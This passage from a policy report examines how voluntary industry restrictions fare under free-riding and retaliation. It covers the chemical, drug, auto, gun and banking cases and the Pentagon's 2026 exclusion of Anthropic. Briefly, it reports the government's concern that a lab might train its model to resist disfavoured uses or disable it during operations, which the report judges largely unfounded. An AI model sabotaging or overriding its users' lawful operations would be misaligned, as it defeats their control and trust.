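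But Innes and Sam also adjusted for time effects and still found the largest reduction of all. This may be partly because they measured releases in toxicity-weighted pounds. The average participant in their sample released nearly eight times as many of these pounds as the average nonparticipant in 1990. Suppose every firm had cut its releases by 40% for reasons unrelated to the program. Participants would have cut far more pounds than nonparticipants. In a model where the time effect is the same number of pounds for every firm, that difference, about 35% of participants' releases, could then be counted as an effect of the program.

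Innes and Sam controlled for firm size and for the decision to join, which should remove some of this distortion but perhaps not all. The gap is much smaller in their unadjusted data. From 1991 to 1995, participants reduced their releases by an average of 50% and nonparticipants by 34%, a difference of about 17 percentage points, which is much closer to Khanna and Damon's estimate than to Innes and Sam's own. The timing is also a little suspicious. Between 70% and 85% of the estimated effect came in 1992, when companies that had joined only the year before would have had little time to redesign their plants. Some may have joined knowing that large cuts were already on the way.

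Data on individual plants are consistent with a modest benefit from the 33/50 program, and also with none. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, and found that plants that made their own commitment did no better than those that did not. That comparison would miss the effect of a company that joined and then cleaned up all its plants. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants cut their releases faster, but that the effect was weaker when the researchers used data on which firms had joined.

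Participants in the 33/50 program may have received a more valuable reward than a certificate. Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. The EPA had said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, but companies that had recently faced more inspections were more likely to join, perhaps because they expected some relief anyway. The program is therefore evidence of what firms do when the government quietly rewards restraint, whereas Anthropic lost government business over its restrictions.

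Reviews of several programs also suggest that their effects are small. Morgenstern and Pizer examined seven prominent programs, including 33/50, and their summary in Resources, *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, puts the typical reduction at about 5%. They considered this worthwhile, but thought voluntary programs were hard to justify where society wants dramatic changes. Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine studies and were disappointed. In Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall partly blames weak goals, and says that companies outside a program may set stronger ones.

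### When a code has sanctions

Drug companies in Britain and Sweden police their own marketing, and unlike the chemical industry they regularly punish offenders. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) covers nine years of decisions by the industry's own enforcement bodies. The British body found breaches in 597 cases and the Swedish one in 536, more than one a week in each country, and most involved misleading promotion.

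In Sweden, the industry's own monitors brought 47% of the complaints. In Britain they brought only two in nine years, so enforcement depended on others, such as rival companies and health professionals, to notice and report misleading claims. Rivals can do this well because they understand the product and stand to gain if a false claim disappears, but they have little reason to report a practice they also use.

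Britain had a wider range of sanctions than Sweden, and its enforcement body could audit or publicly reprimand a company as well as charge it money. The charges were tiny in both countries. They averaged €765,000 a year for the whole British drug industry, about 0.005% of sales, and €447,000 for the Swedish one, about 0.014% of sales. Each breach cost on the order of €10,000, which a successful drug can earn in minutes.

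The enforcement bodies classed nearly a fifth of the breaches as serious, and seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each. Repeat offenses on this scale suggest the sanctions were a weak deterrent. However, the number of breaches alone does not measure how much misleading promotion the codes prevented, because nobody knows how companies would have behaved without them. A country that monitors its companies more closely will also find more breaches, even if their conduct is no worse.

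The trade association for chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, used a harsher sanction. It suspended several members in 1992 for missing a deadline to report on their own practices, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It expelled three members in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies to an outside reviewer, and later another nine for refusing inspections of their premises. According to Nash, distributors wanted a strict program because the manufacturers that supplied them were each demanding separate audits, and a single trusted audit could replace them. An expelled distributor therefore risked losing its suppliers. Nash suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, but had no data on whether the distributors' code reduced pollution.

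The American nuclear industry had a regulator to back up its program. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its assessments of members to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite researchers who credit the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. They note that the institute oversaw fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and that regulation had already reduced competition among its members.

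### Punishing a kept promise

In all these programs, the sanctions fell on members that broke their promises, whereas retaliation hurts firms that keep theirs. The finding that programs need sanctions therefore does not imply that retaliation would strengthen commitments. These studies also do not measure how much harm retaliation does, because they include no case in which a government or customer punished a chemical company for reducing its pollution.

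The nearest equivalent to a penalty in these programs is a competitive disadvantage. Khanna and Damon found that joining 33/50 lowered a company's current return on investment but raised investors' expectations of its long-run profits. Firms joined anyway, perhaps because they expected to recover the cost. A lab excluded from government contracts may not expect to recover its losses.

Decay may also proceed differently among AI labs because there are so few of them. A large company suffers more of the damage when its industry loses public trust, so it has a stronger reason to protect that trust. King and Lenox found that large, well-known chemical companies were the most likely to be members. Each frontier lab therefore has more to lose from free-riding than a typical chemical company did. But labs have no counterpart to the Toxic Release Inventory, which provides annual figures on every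 large plant. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

Free-riding and retaliation should also affect different promises. Free-riding is easiest where outsiders cannot see what a firm does, as when a lab promises thorough model testing but runs the tests in private. Retaliation needs a visible target, such as a contract term. If labs' private testing gets worse while their contract terms stay the same, free-riding is the likelier cause. If labs drop contract terms soon after a rival is punished but test as carefully as before, retaliation is the better explanation.

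## What happened to companies punished for voluntary restrictions

Carmakers, a gun maker, banks and drug companies have restricted themselves in ways that a government or their customers opposed. Four carmakers kept their promise through a federal investigation. The gun maker lost roughly half its sales, and its agreement lapsed. The largest American banks left their climate alliance, but most kept their own climate targets. Drug companies that refused to supply drugs for executions suffered little retaliation, and their competitors also refused.

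### The California car deal

In 2019 the Trump administration was preparing to freeze federal limits on cars' greenhouse gas emissions. California could legally set stricter limits, and 13 other states followed its rules, so carmakers might have had to build to two standards. In July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut the emissions of the new cars they sold nationwide by 3.7% a year for five years, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. The rules then in force required cuts of 4.7% a year for four years. Both schedules add up to a little over 17%, so the companies mainly gained an extra year, and in return they did not challenge California's rules. The deal was a restriction only in comparison with the planned federal freeze.

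John W. Elias, a career lawyer in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, later testified to Congress that President Trump criticized Ford on Twitter on August 21, and that the next day the division's political leaders told staff to open an antitrust investigation of the four companies (*Testimony of John W. Elias*, 2020). In September the administration revoked California's authority to set its own standards. Fortune (2019) reported that federal agencies also warned the state to "disassociate" itself from the deal.

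The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) denied any political interference in a letter to a senator. It said that its evaluation had begun in early August, and that the companies' announcement looked like an agreement between competitors because it used the words "we all agree" and had a single block of signatures. The two accounts are compatible, because officials could have started an analysis before the tweets and turned it into an investigation because of them. The department's later actions are harder to explain as ordinary enforcement. By November 8 each company had sworn that it had dealt with California separately, which removed the basis for the case. Instead of closing it, political leaders told staff to examine California's plan to buy state vehicles, fewer than 2,700 a year, only from carmakers that met the stricter standards. The division closed the investigation in February 2020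 without finding a violation.

The investigation's cost to the carmakers is hard to estimate, but Elias gives an example of how much an inquiry can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. The division also investigated a merger between two cannabis companies, MedMen and PharmaCann, although its staff saw no likely threat to competition. The companies handed over 1.3 million documents, and the division took no action, but the merger still collapsed. MedMen's share price fell by about a third in the meantime, perhaps partly for other reasons. The four carmakers, being large, could absorb an investigation much more easily.

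None of the four left the deal, but some companies that were expected to join did not. In August 2019 California's governor confirmed that Mercedes-Benz would sign, according to Axios' *Big Auto's rupture with Trump* (2019). It never did, and the reasons are unclear. Planetizen's *Another Automaker Shows Interest in California Deal on Auto Emissions* (2019) quotes Mary Nichols, the state's top air quality official, as saying that several companies would join "as soon as they felt free to do so". She said this before the investigation opened, so companies were already wary of the administration.

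In November the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Automakers to Join California Deal* (2019) urged Volvo, Jaguar Land Rover and Mercedes maker Daimler to sign despite the investigation. Only Volvo did. It announced its decision on March 31, 2020, about seven weeks after the investigation closed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Volvo Cars Joining California Pact to Cut CO2 from Vehicles* (2020). That timing is consistent with the investigation having deterred Volvo from signing earlier. But Volvo said the nationwide agreement it wanted had not happened, and the administration completed its weaker federal standards that month, so Volvo may simply have stopped waiting for a compromise.

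Other carmakers openly sided with the administration. *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California* (Krisher and Knickmeyer, 2019) reports that General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller companies joined a lawsuit in October 2019 to argue against California's authority. The companies may have feared retaliation or may have preferred weaker rules, and we can't tell which from their conduct.

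The change of government after the 2020 election made it safer for carmakers to side with California. The Biden administration restored the state's authority in 2022, and the California Governor's Office's *ICYMI* (2022) records that Ford, Volkswagen, BMW, Honda and Volvo went to court that year to defend it. Fiat Chrysler had opposed California under the previous president. The California Governor's Office's *Stellantis Partners with California on Clean Car Standards* (2024) announces that its successor, Stellantis, signed its own agreement with the state in March 2024.

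The agreements also survived Trump's return to office. In June 2025 he signed a resolution of Congress that removed California's authority again, but *Six Automakers Still Bound By California Emission Laws* (Reynolds, 2025) reported that all six agreements remained in force. Stellantis and Volvo confirmed that they were complying, while the other four did not comment. Complying cost them little by then, because the shared targets ended with the 2026 model year and the companies could largely meet them by selling more hybrids and other efficient models. *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* (Beamer, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a judge temporarily barred the EPA from requiring congressional approval of the exemption that lets California set its own standards.

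Truck makers gave in to a similar investigation. In July 2023, four companies with about 99% of the American heavy-duty truck market signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California. They promised to follow the state's emissions rules even if a court found California had no power to impose them. The Federal Trade Commission investigated, and by August 2025 all four had promised in writing never to enforce the agreement against each other and never to sign another with the same features, according to the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025).

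The truck makers had a weaker legal position than the carmakers because they had all signed one document, whereas each carmaker finalized its own contract with the state. They also had more to gain by giving in. The FTC cited a trucking association's testimony that a battery-powered truck costs two to three times as much as a diesel one. Once the federal government had removed California's authority, a truck maker that kept the promise would have been restricting its sales of cheaper trucks to follow rules the state could no longer enforce.

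### Smith & Wesson and the boycott

On March 17, 2000, the Clinton administration announced an agreement with Smith & Wesson, the country's largest gun maker (The White House, *Clinton Administration Reaches Historic Agreement with Smith and Wesson*, 2000). The company promised that its new guns would not take magazines holding more than ten rounds and that its dealers would apply background checks more strictly. It also agreed to pay for a campaign about the risks of keeping guns at home, according to the federal housing department (HUD), which helped negotiate the deal.

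Smith & Wesson acted under the threat of lawsuits. HUD had planned to help 3,200 public housing authorities sue gun makers, and several cities had already sued. In exchange for its promises, the company got assurances that HUD and the attorneys general of New York and Connecticut would not sue. Kopel (2000) pointed out in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* that only some of the cities dropped their cases. Kopel criticized the deal, but also reported the company's defense that fighting the lawsuits would have put it out of business. The company therefore expected its commitment to save it a lot of money, mostly in legal costs.

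Gun owners and dealers organized a boycott of Smith & Wesson over its gun safety agreement. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun rights group, had condemned the agreement within three days as "a futile act of craven self-interest", in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). A company spokesman said that sales fell by roughly half, according to HeraldNet's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001), while HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* puts the fall at 40%. The company closed two factories and laid off about 125 workers in October 2000. By then Sturm, Ruger & Co. had overtaken it in handgun sales by volume. In May 2001 its British owner sold it for $15 million, far less than it had paid.

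The boycott probably did not cause the whole decline. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* described a national fall in handgun sales, partly because crime had dropped and fewer people were buying guns for self-defense. One of Georgia's largest gun shops reported that sales were down about 20% in a year. If Smith & Wesson would have lost 20% of its sales anyway, the boycott accounted for half of a 40% fall, or three-fifths of a 50% fall. One shop is a poor guide to the national market, but the penalty is still severe after this rough adjustment.

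The boycott almost bankrupted Smith & Wesson, according to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by the campaign group Smoking Gun. The new owner, Saf-T-Hammer, made trigger locks and lock boxes, and its founder planned to add them to the Smith & Wesson range, according to the Bangor Daily News. A former Smith & Wesson vice-president returned to run the company, the Bush administration abandoned the agreement, and within a few years the gun maker was recovering its position. Customers came back even though the company openly sold safety devices, so they had presumably objected less to the devices than to a deal with an administration they regarded as hostile.

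No other large gun maker signed a similar agreement. The boycott gave them a strong reason not to, and also a chance to sell guns to customers who were avoiding Smith & Wesson. But most of the industry had opposed such restrictions before the boycott began, so some of these companies would have refused anyway. Unlike in the carmakers' case, no company had publicly prepared to join and then held back.

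### Banks and the net-zero alliance

In 2021 more than 100 banks joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, pledging to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. By October 2024 the alliance had 144 members in 44 countries, with combined assets of $74 trillion, according to Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust*. The attorneys general of 19 Republican-led states had been investigating the largest American members since 2022. In 2023 many of the biggest members of a similar alliance of insurers left amid warnings from Republican attorneys general that joint climate targets might break antitrust law.

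Goldman Sachs left the Net Zero Banking Alliance on December 6, 2024, a month after Trump won the presidential election. The other five of the six largest American banks left by early January, followed by five of the largest Canadian banks, according to a timeline in ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*. *The domino effect of departures*, from Trade Treasury Payments, counts 18 members lost between October 2024 and July 2025. The alliance closed in October 2025, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025).

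None of the banks gave an official reason for leaving, according to an article republished by Changemakr Asia, though observers blamed political pressure. The timing supports this explanation. The six American banks stayed for two years after the states began investigating, then left within about a month of each other, before Trump took office. They were apparently responding to a penalty they expected rather than one they had already suffered. In Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025), climate finance researcher Truzaar Dordi called the election "absolutely a catalyst" but said the decline had begun earlier.

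Share prices help explain why the departures came so close together. A study of 102 listed banks found that leaving had no statistically significant effect on a bank's share price on average. The American banks that left tended to do better than others, which suggests that investors saw membership as a political liability in the United States. Shares in the remaining members fell on several of the exit dates. Each departure may therefore have made membership more costly for the banks that stayed, and even a bank with no objection to the alliance could have decided not to be among the last to leave.

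Of the six American banks that left the alliance, only Wells Fargo also abandoned its own targets for 2030 and 2050, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. In *Trump dunks on the NZBA with Wall Street exodus*, the asset manager Vontobel interpreted the departures as a preference for not advertising the commitment. However, keeping a target may have little effect on a bank's loans, and the Sierra Club judged the banks' remaining targets insufficient to meet global climate goals.

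The alliance does not seem to have changed lending much, even at its height. Economists who compared members' loans with those of other banks found no evidence that members were withdrawing from high-emission industries. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest rates, and companies that borrowed from them were no more likely to set climate targets. Those findings do not show how lending changed after the departures, but they suggest that members had barely restricted their lending before then. The alliance's collapse under political pressure is therefore weaker evidence of what retaliation would do to a commitment that a company was keeping at real expense.

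Dordi argued that banks had cited their membership whenever regulators or shareholders pressed them on climate, and that the collapse could build momentum for stricter regulation by discrediting this voluntary alternative. This is still a prediction, but it is consistent with the experiments showing that voluntary programs weaken demand for regulation.

### Drug makers and executions

Drug companies' limits on selling their products for executions closely resemble an AI lab's usage restrictions. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck, then the only maker of the sedative pentobarbital, announced a distribution system to keep the drug out of prisons, which were using it for lethal injections. The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015) quotes the company as opposing "the distressing misuse of our product".

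Pfizer adopted similar controls on seven drugs in May 2016. Wholesalers had to agree not to resell the drugs to prisons for executions, and government buyers had to certify that they would use them only to treat patients, according to WGBH's *Pfizer to Stop Selling Drugs for Use in Lethal Injections* (2016). Pfizer gave up very little. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) explains that Pfizer had never been known to supply executions itself, but in 2015 it bought Hospira, whose drugs states had used in them. Medical Xpress (2016) counted 28 executions in the United States in 2015, so even a company that supplied all of them would have earned almost nothing from it.

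States mostly looked for other suppliers instead of punishing the companies. Several turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws that kept their suppliers' names secret. A Texas official did not expect Pfizer's decision to affect the state's executions, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. Utah approved firing squads as a fallback, and Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas.

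States could not always find alternatives easily. Alabama asked about 30 compounding pharmacies for execution drugs and all refused, while Arkansas obtained a restricted drug from a source it kept secret, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reiterate Opposition to Participating in Executions*. Georgia postponed two executions in 2015 because its pentobarbital had turned cloudy. The restriction made executions harder, but it also pushed states toward less reliable drugs and more secrecy. A usage restriction can therefore last and spread without stopping the use it forbids.

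The drug companies looking on reacted very differently from the gun makers. When Pfizer restricted the use of its drugs in executions, it joined 24 companies that already had restrictions, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. After Pfizer's announcement, no company with federal approval to make the drugs used in executions still allowed states to use them for that purpose, campaigner Maya Foa says in ABA Journal's *Pfizer bans use of its drugs in executions through distribution controls*.

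Foa's organization, Reprieve, had warned drug makers about the danger of being among the last to restrict their drugs. As more companies did so, states would rely on the few that had not, and those companies would risk lawsuits and bad publicity after botched executions. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* cites a lawsuit against Hospira as an example. Reprieve was trying to persuade companies and had reason to emphasize the danger, but the states' conduct supports its argument. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *As Legitimate Market for Execution Drugs Dries Up, States' Secret Execution Practices*, states kept suppliers' names secret largely because they feared losing those suppliers if the public found out. Publicity was therefore a greater threat to drug companies without restrictions than to those with them.

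### Conditions that separate the outcomes

Four cases cannot establish which conditions protect a commitment, especially when there are five plausible conditions and several of them changed together. The cases are also famous because a company announced a restriction and somebody objected. A company that privately gave up a planned restriction would not appear among them, and neither would one whose customers accepted a restriction without complaint. The cases are more useful for rejecting simple rules, such as that retaliation always destroys commitments or that companies are always safer acting together. The entries in this table are partly matters of judgment:

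| Condition | Carmakers | Smith & Wesson | American banks | Drug makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the punisher | Limited; they sold mainly to the public | Very high; its customers were the punishers | Moderate; officials could investigate and regulate them | Very low; prisons bought little |
| Firms acting together | Four, later six, with separate contracts | One | 144 in one alliance | About 25, each with its own policy |
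| Support from other buyers | California and states that followed its rules | Too little to replace lost sales | Weak | Strong among health professionals |
| Expected life of the hostile government | An election was little more than a year away | Customers were hostile; the friendly government left within a year | At least four years | Indefinite in some states |
| Legal protection | Strong once they showed they had acted separately | None against a boycott | Uncertain under antitrust law | Strong; they could choose their buyers |
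| Result | Kept the promise | Agreement lapsed | Left the alliance; five of six kept targets | Restriction spread |

Dependence on the punisher best explains the difference between Smith & Wesson and the drug makers. Smith & Wesson could not replace the gun owners who boycotted it, whereas a drug company could lose every prison as a customer with little effect on its sales. Dependence explains the banks less well. They held out while states investigated them for two years, and left only when a hostile federal government was also about to take office. They may therefore have been reacting to the number of potential punishers as much as to the power of any one.

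Adopting similar restrictions to other companies protected a company only when it could defend the decision as its own. The drug makers reached similar policies separately, and the carmakers escaped the antitrust case by showing that each had made its own deal with California. The truck makers had the support of almost their entire industry, but their single agreement gave the FTC an obvious target. The banks' alliance was even larger, but members still rushed to leave. AI labs may therefore be safer adopting similar restrictions independently than signing a joint promise, although independent promises are easier to abandon one at a time.

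Support from other buyers matters most when it is large enough to offset the penalty. California could buy very few cars itself, but it could accept the carmakers' terms as compliance in a huge market, and other states promised to support the agreements too. Smith & Wesson's allies in government could spare it some lawsuits but could not supply enough customers to replace those who left. The drug makers' refusal to take part in executions fitted the ethics of the doctors and pharmacists who used their products.

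How long a company expects a hostile government to last affects its decision only in relation to how long its commitment lasts. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and their agreements ran until 2026, well beyond the next election, so they had reason to keep working toward standards that a later president might restore. A bank could leave the alliance at once and rejoin in a friendlier period, at least until the alliance closed. Smith & Wesson faced the opposite problem, because the administration that had negotiated its agreement left office ten months later, while the customers who hated the agreement remained.

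Legal protection helped companies most when the punisher needed a legal case. The Justice Department could not sustain its antitrust investigation after the carmakers swore that they had acted separately. Smith & Wesson had no comparable claim to disprove, because customers don't need a legal case to boycott a company. A government that objects as a customer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, has some of the same freedom to act without one.

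## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

During a dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a danger to military systems, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying its AI from another lab, and Anthropic never denied that it had that right. Two courts have since examined the government's actions and disagreed about its motives.

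### From contract to exclusion

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic, described what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had Claude Gov, a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

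In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials in a memorandum to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. That part of the memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Later that month, Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies in a long published essay, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

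Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

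Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

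The department prepared the formal documents afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed designations under two different laws on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By March 6, the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

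### The case for each side

The government argued that elected officials and their appointees, not a company, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Having to call a supplier during an operation takes some control away from the commander, even if the supplier always agrees.

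The government also argued that it could not depend on a supplier that shapes how its product behaves. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, and its restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Even if a contract forbids the supplier to interfere, the customer can't know from it how next year's model will behave in an unusual situation. Judge Gregory Katsas made this point during the appeal, saying that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

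Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, made a narrower argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a "mission-critical" system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic based its case first on what it knew about its own model. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On this view, "any lawful use" is a poor safety standard, because a use can be lawful even if the model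 is not good enough for it.

The company added that it could enforce the limits only through the contract. It could not see the department's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. If the department still found the limits unacceptable, it could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

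Anthropic's technical evidence largely dispelled the fear that the company might turn Claude off during a battle. Michael warned of this in a declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. In the California case, the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The incidents the government cited were less serious than they first sounded. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei had confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

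The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic's future models. It had some reason to worry, because training can affect a model's behavior in ways that tests miss, and a company that objects to a use has some motive to train its model against it. But a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to start by announcing its objections and offering to leave. And while distrust is a reason to keep Claude out of military systems, it doesn't give the Federal Housing Finance Agency a reason to stop using it.

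### Did the government punish the restriction or the publicity?

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department had accepted the two limits for two years, while giving the company security clearances and consistent praise. Nobody in the department raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. In his risk assessment, Michael wrote that the danger had increased because Anthropic was using the negotiations for its "own public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Lin thought Michael's friendly email of March 4 was also consistent with retaliation, because it suggested that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they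 had punished the company in public.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion on September 25. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the key passage, in which Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the department still awarded it a large contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

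Both judges relied on the department's long period of good relations with Anthropic. Lin reasoned that the department could not be punishing Anthropic for its limits, because it had tolerated them before. Katsas used the same reasoning to rule out Anthropic's advocacy as the cause. Since the department had long tolerated both, its past tolerance doesn't show which one it was punishing. But by February 2026, Hegseth's January order had made the limits unacceptable, and press coverage had turned a contract negotiation into a public test of the department's authority.

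The ultimatum is the best evidence that the department was punishing the restriction. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said he would carry it out if Anthropic did not accept the term. He would presumably have dropped it if Anthropic had signed. Lin was not persuaded, because the government's lawyers later said they feared tampering regardless of what the contract allowed, which she took as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. But the lawyers' arguments months later are weaker evidence of Hegseth's intentions than what he said at the time. However, the early newspaper articles may have provoked the ultimatum.

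Michael's assessment supports both explanations. Of the four reasons he gave why the risk had grown, only Anthropic's hostility in the press was about publicity. The others were its restrictive terms, its supposed demand to approve operations, and its questions about the overseas operation.

His email of March 4 is strong evidence that the department did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but weaker evidence that speech caused the designation. An official who only wanted the two limits removed might have used the designation as leverage and kept bargaining. That motive would also explain why Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have given him Claude without the limits but would not have silenced anyone.

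Leverage does not easily explain why the penalty was so public and so broad. Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media before anyone had written the risk assessment, and they extended it to agencies and companies with no role in military AI. Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and that the intended audience was presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors". Most likely, the administration penalized Anthropic because the company refused the term, and made the penalty so heavy because the company refused in public. A lab that refused in private would be a useful comparison, but outsiders might never hear of such a case.

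Either way, the penalty was retaliation under this report's definition. The courts had to answer a narrower question, because the First Amendment protects speech but does not oblige the government to accept a supplier's terms.

### Why both rulings can stand

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had used two laws, as Lawfare explained in its live coverage of a July hearing. Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Lin could not rule on the department's use of it.

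| | Section 3252 (enacted in 2010) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

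Lin held that the 2010 law targets covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by the law and the department's own rules. He gave Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

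The 2018 law defines risk more broadly, and the D.C. Circuit majority did not require any sign that the supplier meant harm. Anthropic complained in its rehearing request that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government's own motive did matter to the free speech claim, which the majority rejected on the facts.

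Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not rule on free speech. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach". Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary to interpret key points of the law when Congress's own words suggested it was meant for other kinds of threat.

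The rulings on free speech conflict more directly, but the two courts used different tests. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. In California, it had to show only that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. When officials have mixed motives, as they probably did here, the side with the burden of proof can easily lose. The courts also judged different penalties. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered the government-wide ban and the ban on dealings with military contractors.

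Neither ruling overrides the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, while other agencies can still use the model. MeriTalk described much the same situation in April, after Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban and the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion.

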